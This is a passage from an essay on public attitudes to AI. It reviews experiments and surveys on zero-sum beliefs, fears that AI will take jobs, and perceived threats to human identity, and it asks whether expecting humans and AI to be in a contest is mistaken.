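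Chinoy and colleagues did not ask about AI, but if their findings carry over, people in growing economies should find it easier to believe that AI will benefit everyone. A survey reported by GZERO Media (2026) loosely fits this prediction. Opinion on whether AI would improve society was most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. But richer countries have more office jobs for AI to take over, which could explain the pattern on its own.

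### Machines as rivals

Experiments on attitudes to robots show what makes a machine look like a rival. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands.

Viewers who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater practical threat, to jobs, resources and safety, and as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive. They also viewed robots more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain the opposition, but the practical threats often mattered more. A robot that can ignore an order to stop really is more dangerous than one that can't, so these results don't show that the viewers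 were biased.

The four studies in *Suspicious of AI?*, with 1,897 participants in total, examined belief in conspiracy theories that the authorities use AI to oppress humanity or that AI does so itself. People believed these theories more when they saw AI as highly autonomous and less when they saw AI and humans as needing each other. Those who saw this mutual dependence seem to share Samuel Butler's hope that dependence would make machines kind.

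Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, tested whether people believe a machine can gain autonomy only if humans lose it. Across six studies with 39,004 participants, including two representative surveys, most respondents believed this, and it made them less willing to adopt new technology. Whether they were right depends on the machine. A robot that cleans the floor leaves its owner freer to do other things, but a car has only one driver at a time, so software that decides when to brake takes that decision away from the person.

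A threat to human identity may be enough to turn people against AI. In *Defending Human Identity*, a conference poster summarising ten studies, Wang (2026) reports that zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI cause aversion to AI by making it seem more threatening to what it means to be human. The effect is stronger when AI outperforms people and when both do the same task, and weaker when the task is dangerous. People seem to sense something like niche overlap and to mind less when a machine takes over work they would rather avoid.

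Wang also found that people defend themselves by denying that AI is competent. This is risky because someone who sees AI as a rival may then underestimate it, and Fearon gives underestimating an opponent as one reason wars happen.

### What recent surveys find

Most US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 71 per cent held this view, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Just over half of all adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

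Attitudes elsewhere are similar but not uniform. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026) bases that finding on a survey of 37 countries, where concern about AI was most widespread in the rich ones. But the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports that, among more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, about a third saw chatbots and similar AI as an opportunity for their own job, a third as a threat and a third as both.

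None of these surveys asked whether only one kind of mind can last. A person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still think humans and AI will share the world for centuries, or even that everyone will be richer. The people who saw AI as both an opportunity and a threat don't think of it as a simple contest.

Beliefs about jobs may affect who gets a say in the outcome. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* starts with survey data from 38 European countries, where most people thought AI was replacing more work than it was creating. The researchers then showed that this belief makes people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to take part in political debates about future technology, even though AI had so far had only a limited effect on employment. If the people with most to lose stop taking part, others will decide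 how to divide the gains, and the outcome the pessimists fear may become more likely.

### Whether the belief is a mistake

Even if a bias explains why the Highlander assumption feels obvious, the assumption could still be true. The Guelph students were wrong only because of how their university awards grades. If it had allowed just five As per course, they would have been right to expect a low grade after a run of high ones. Whether people and AI are in a contest depends on the resource and the rules for sharing it, not on the psychology of the people who are worried.

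Meegan warned that publicizing zero-sum bias could lead people to dismiss correct zero-sum conclusions. He gave the example of trade agreements, whose supporters should show that the proposed agreement will probably benefit both sides, not just that trade usually does. Similarly, people who expect humans and AI to live in harmony would need to say which resources will stay plentiful and what will ensure that humans keep a share of the rest.

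Hopeful views can have psychological causes too. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a survey in which technical experts were generally more optimistic about AI than the public and gave more weight to its benefits than to its hazards. Experts know more about what AI can do, but many also earn their living from it, and few people like to think their life's work might do harm. The survey can't show which of these explains the difference.

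Nyilasy and colleagues found two ways to make people less averse to new technology: persuading them that autonomy isn't a fixed quantity, and aligning the technology's goals with theirs. Real alignment would remove part of the conflict. Persuasion changes only how people see the conflict, so a company could use it to sell a product that really does take decisions away from users.
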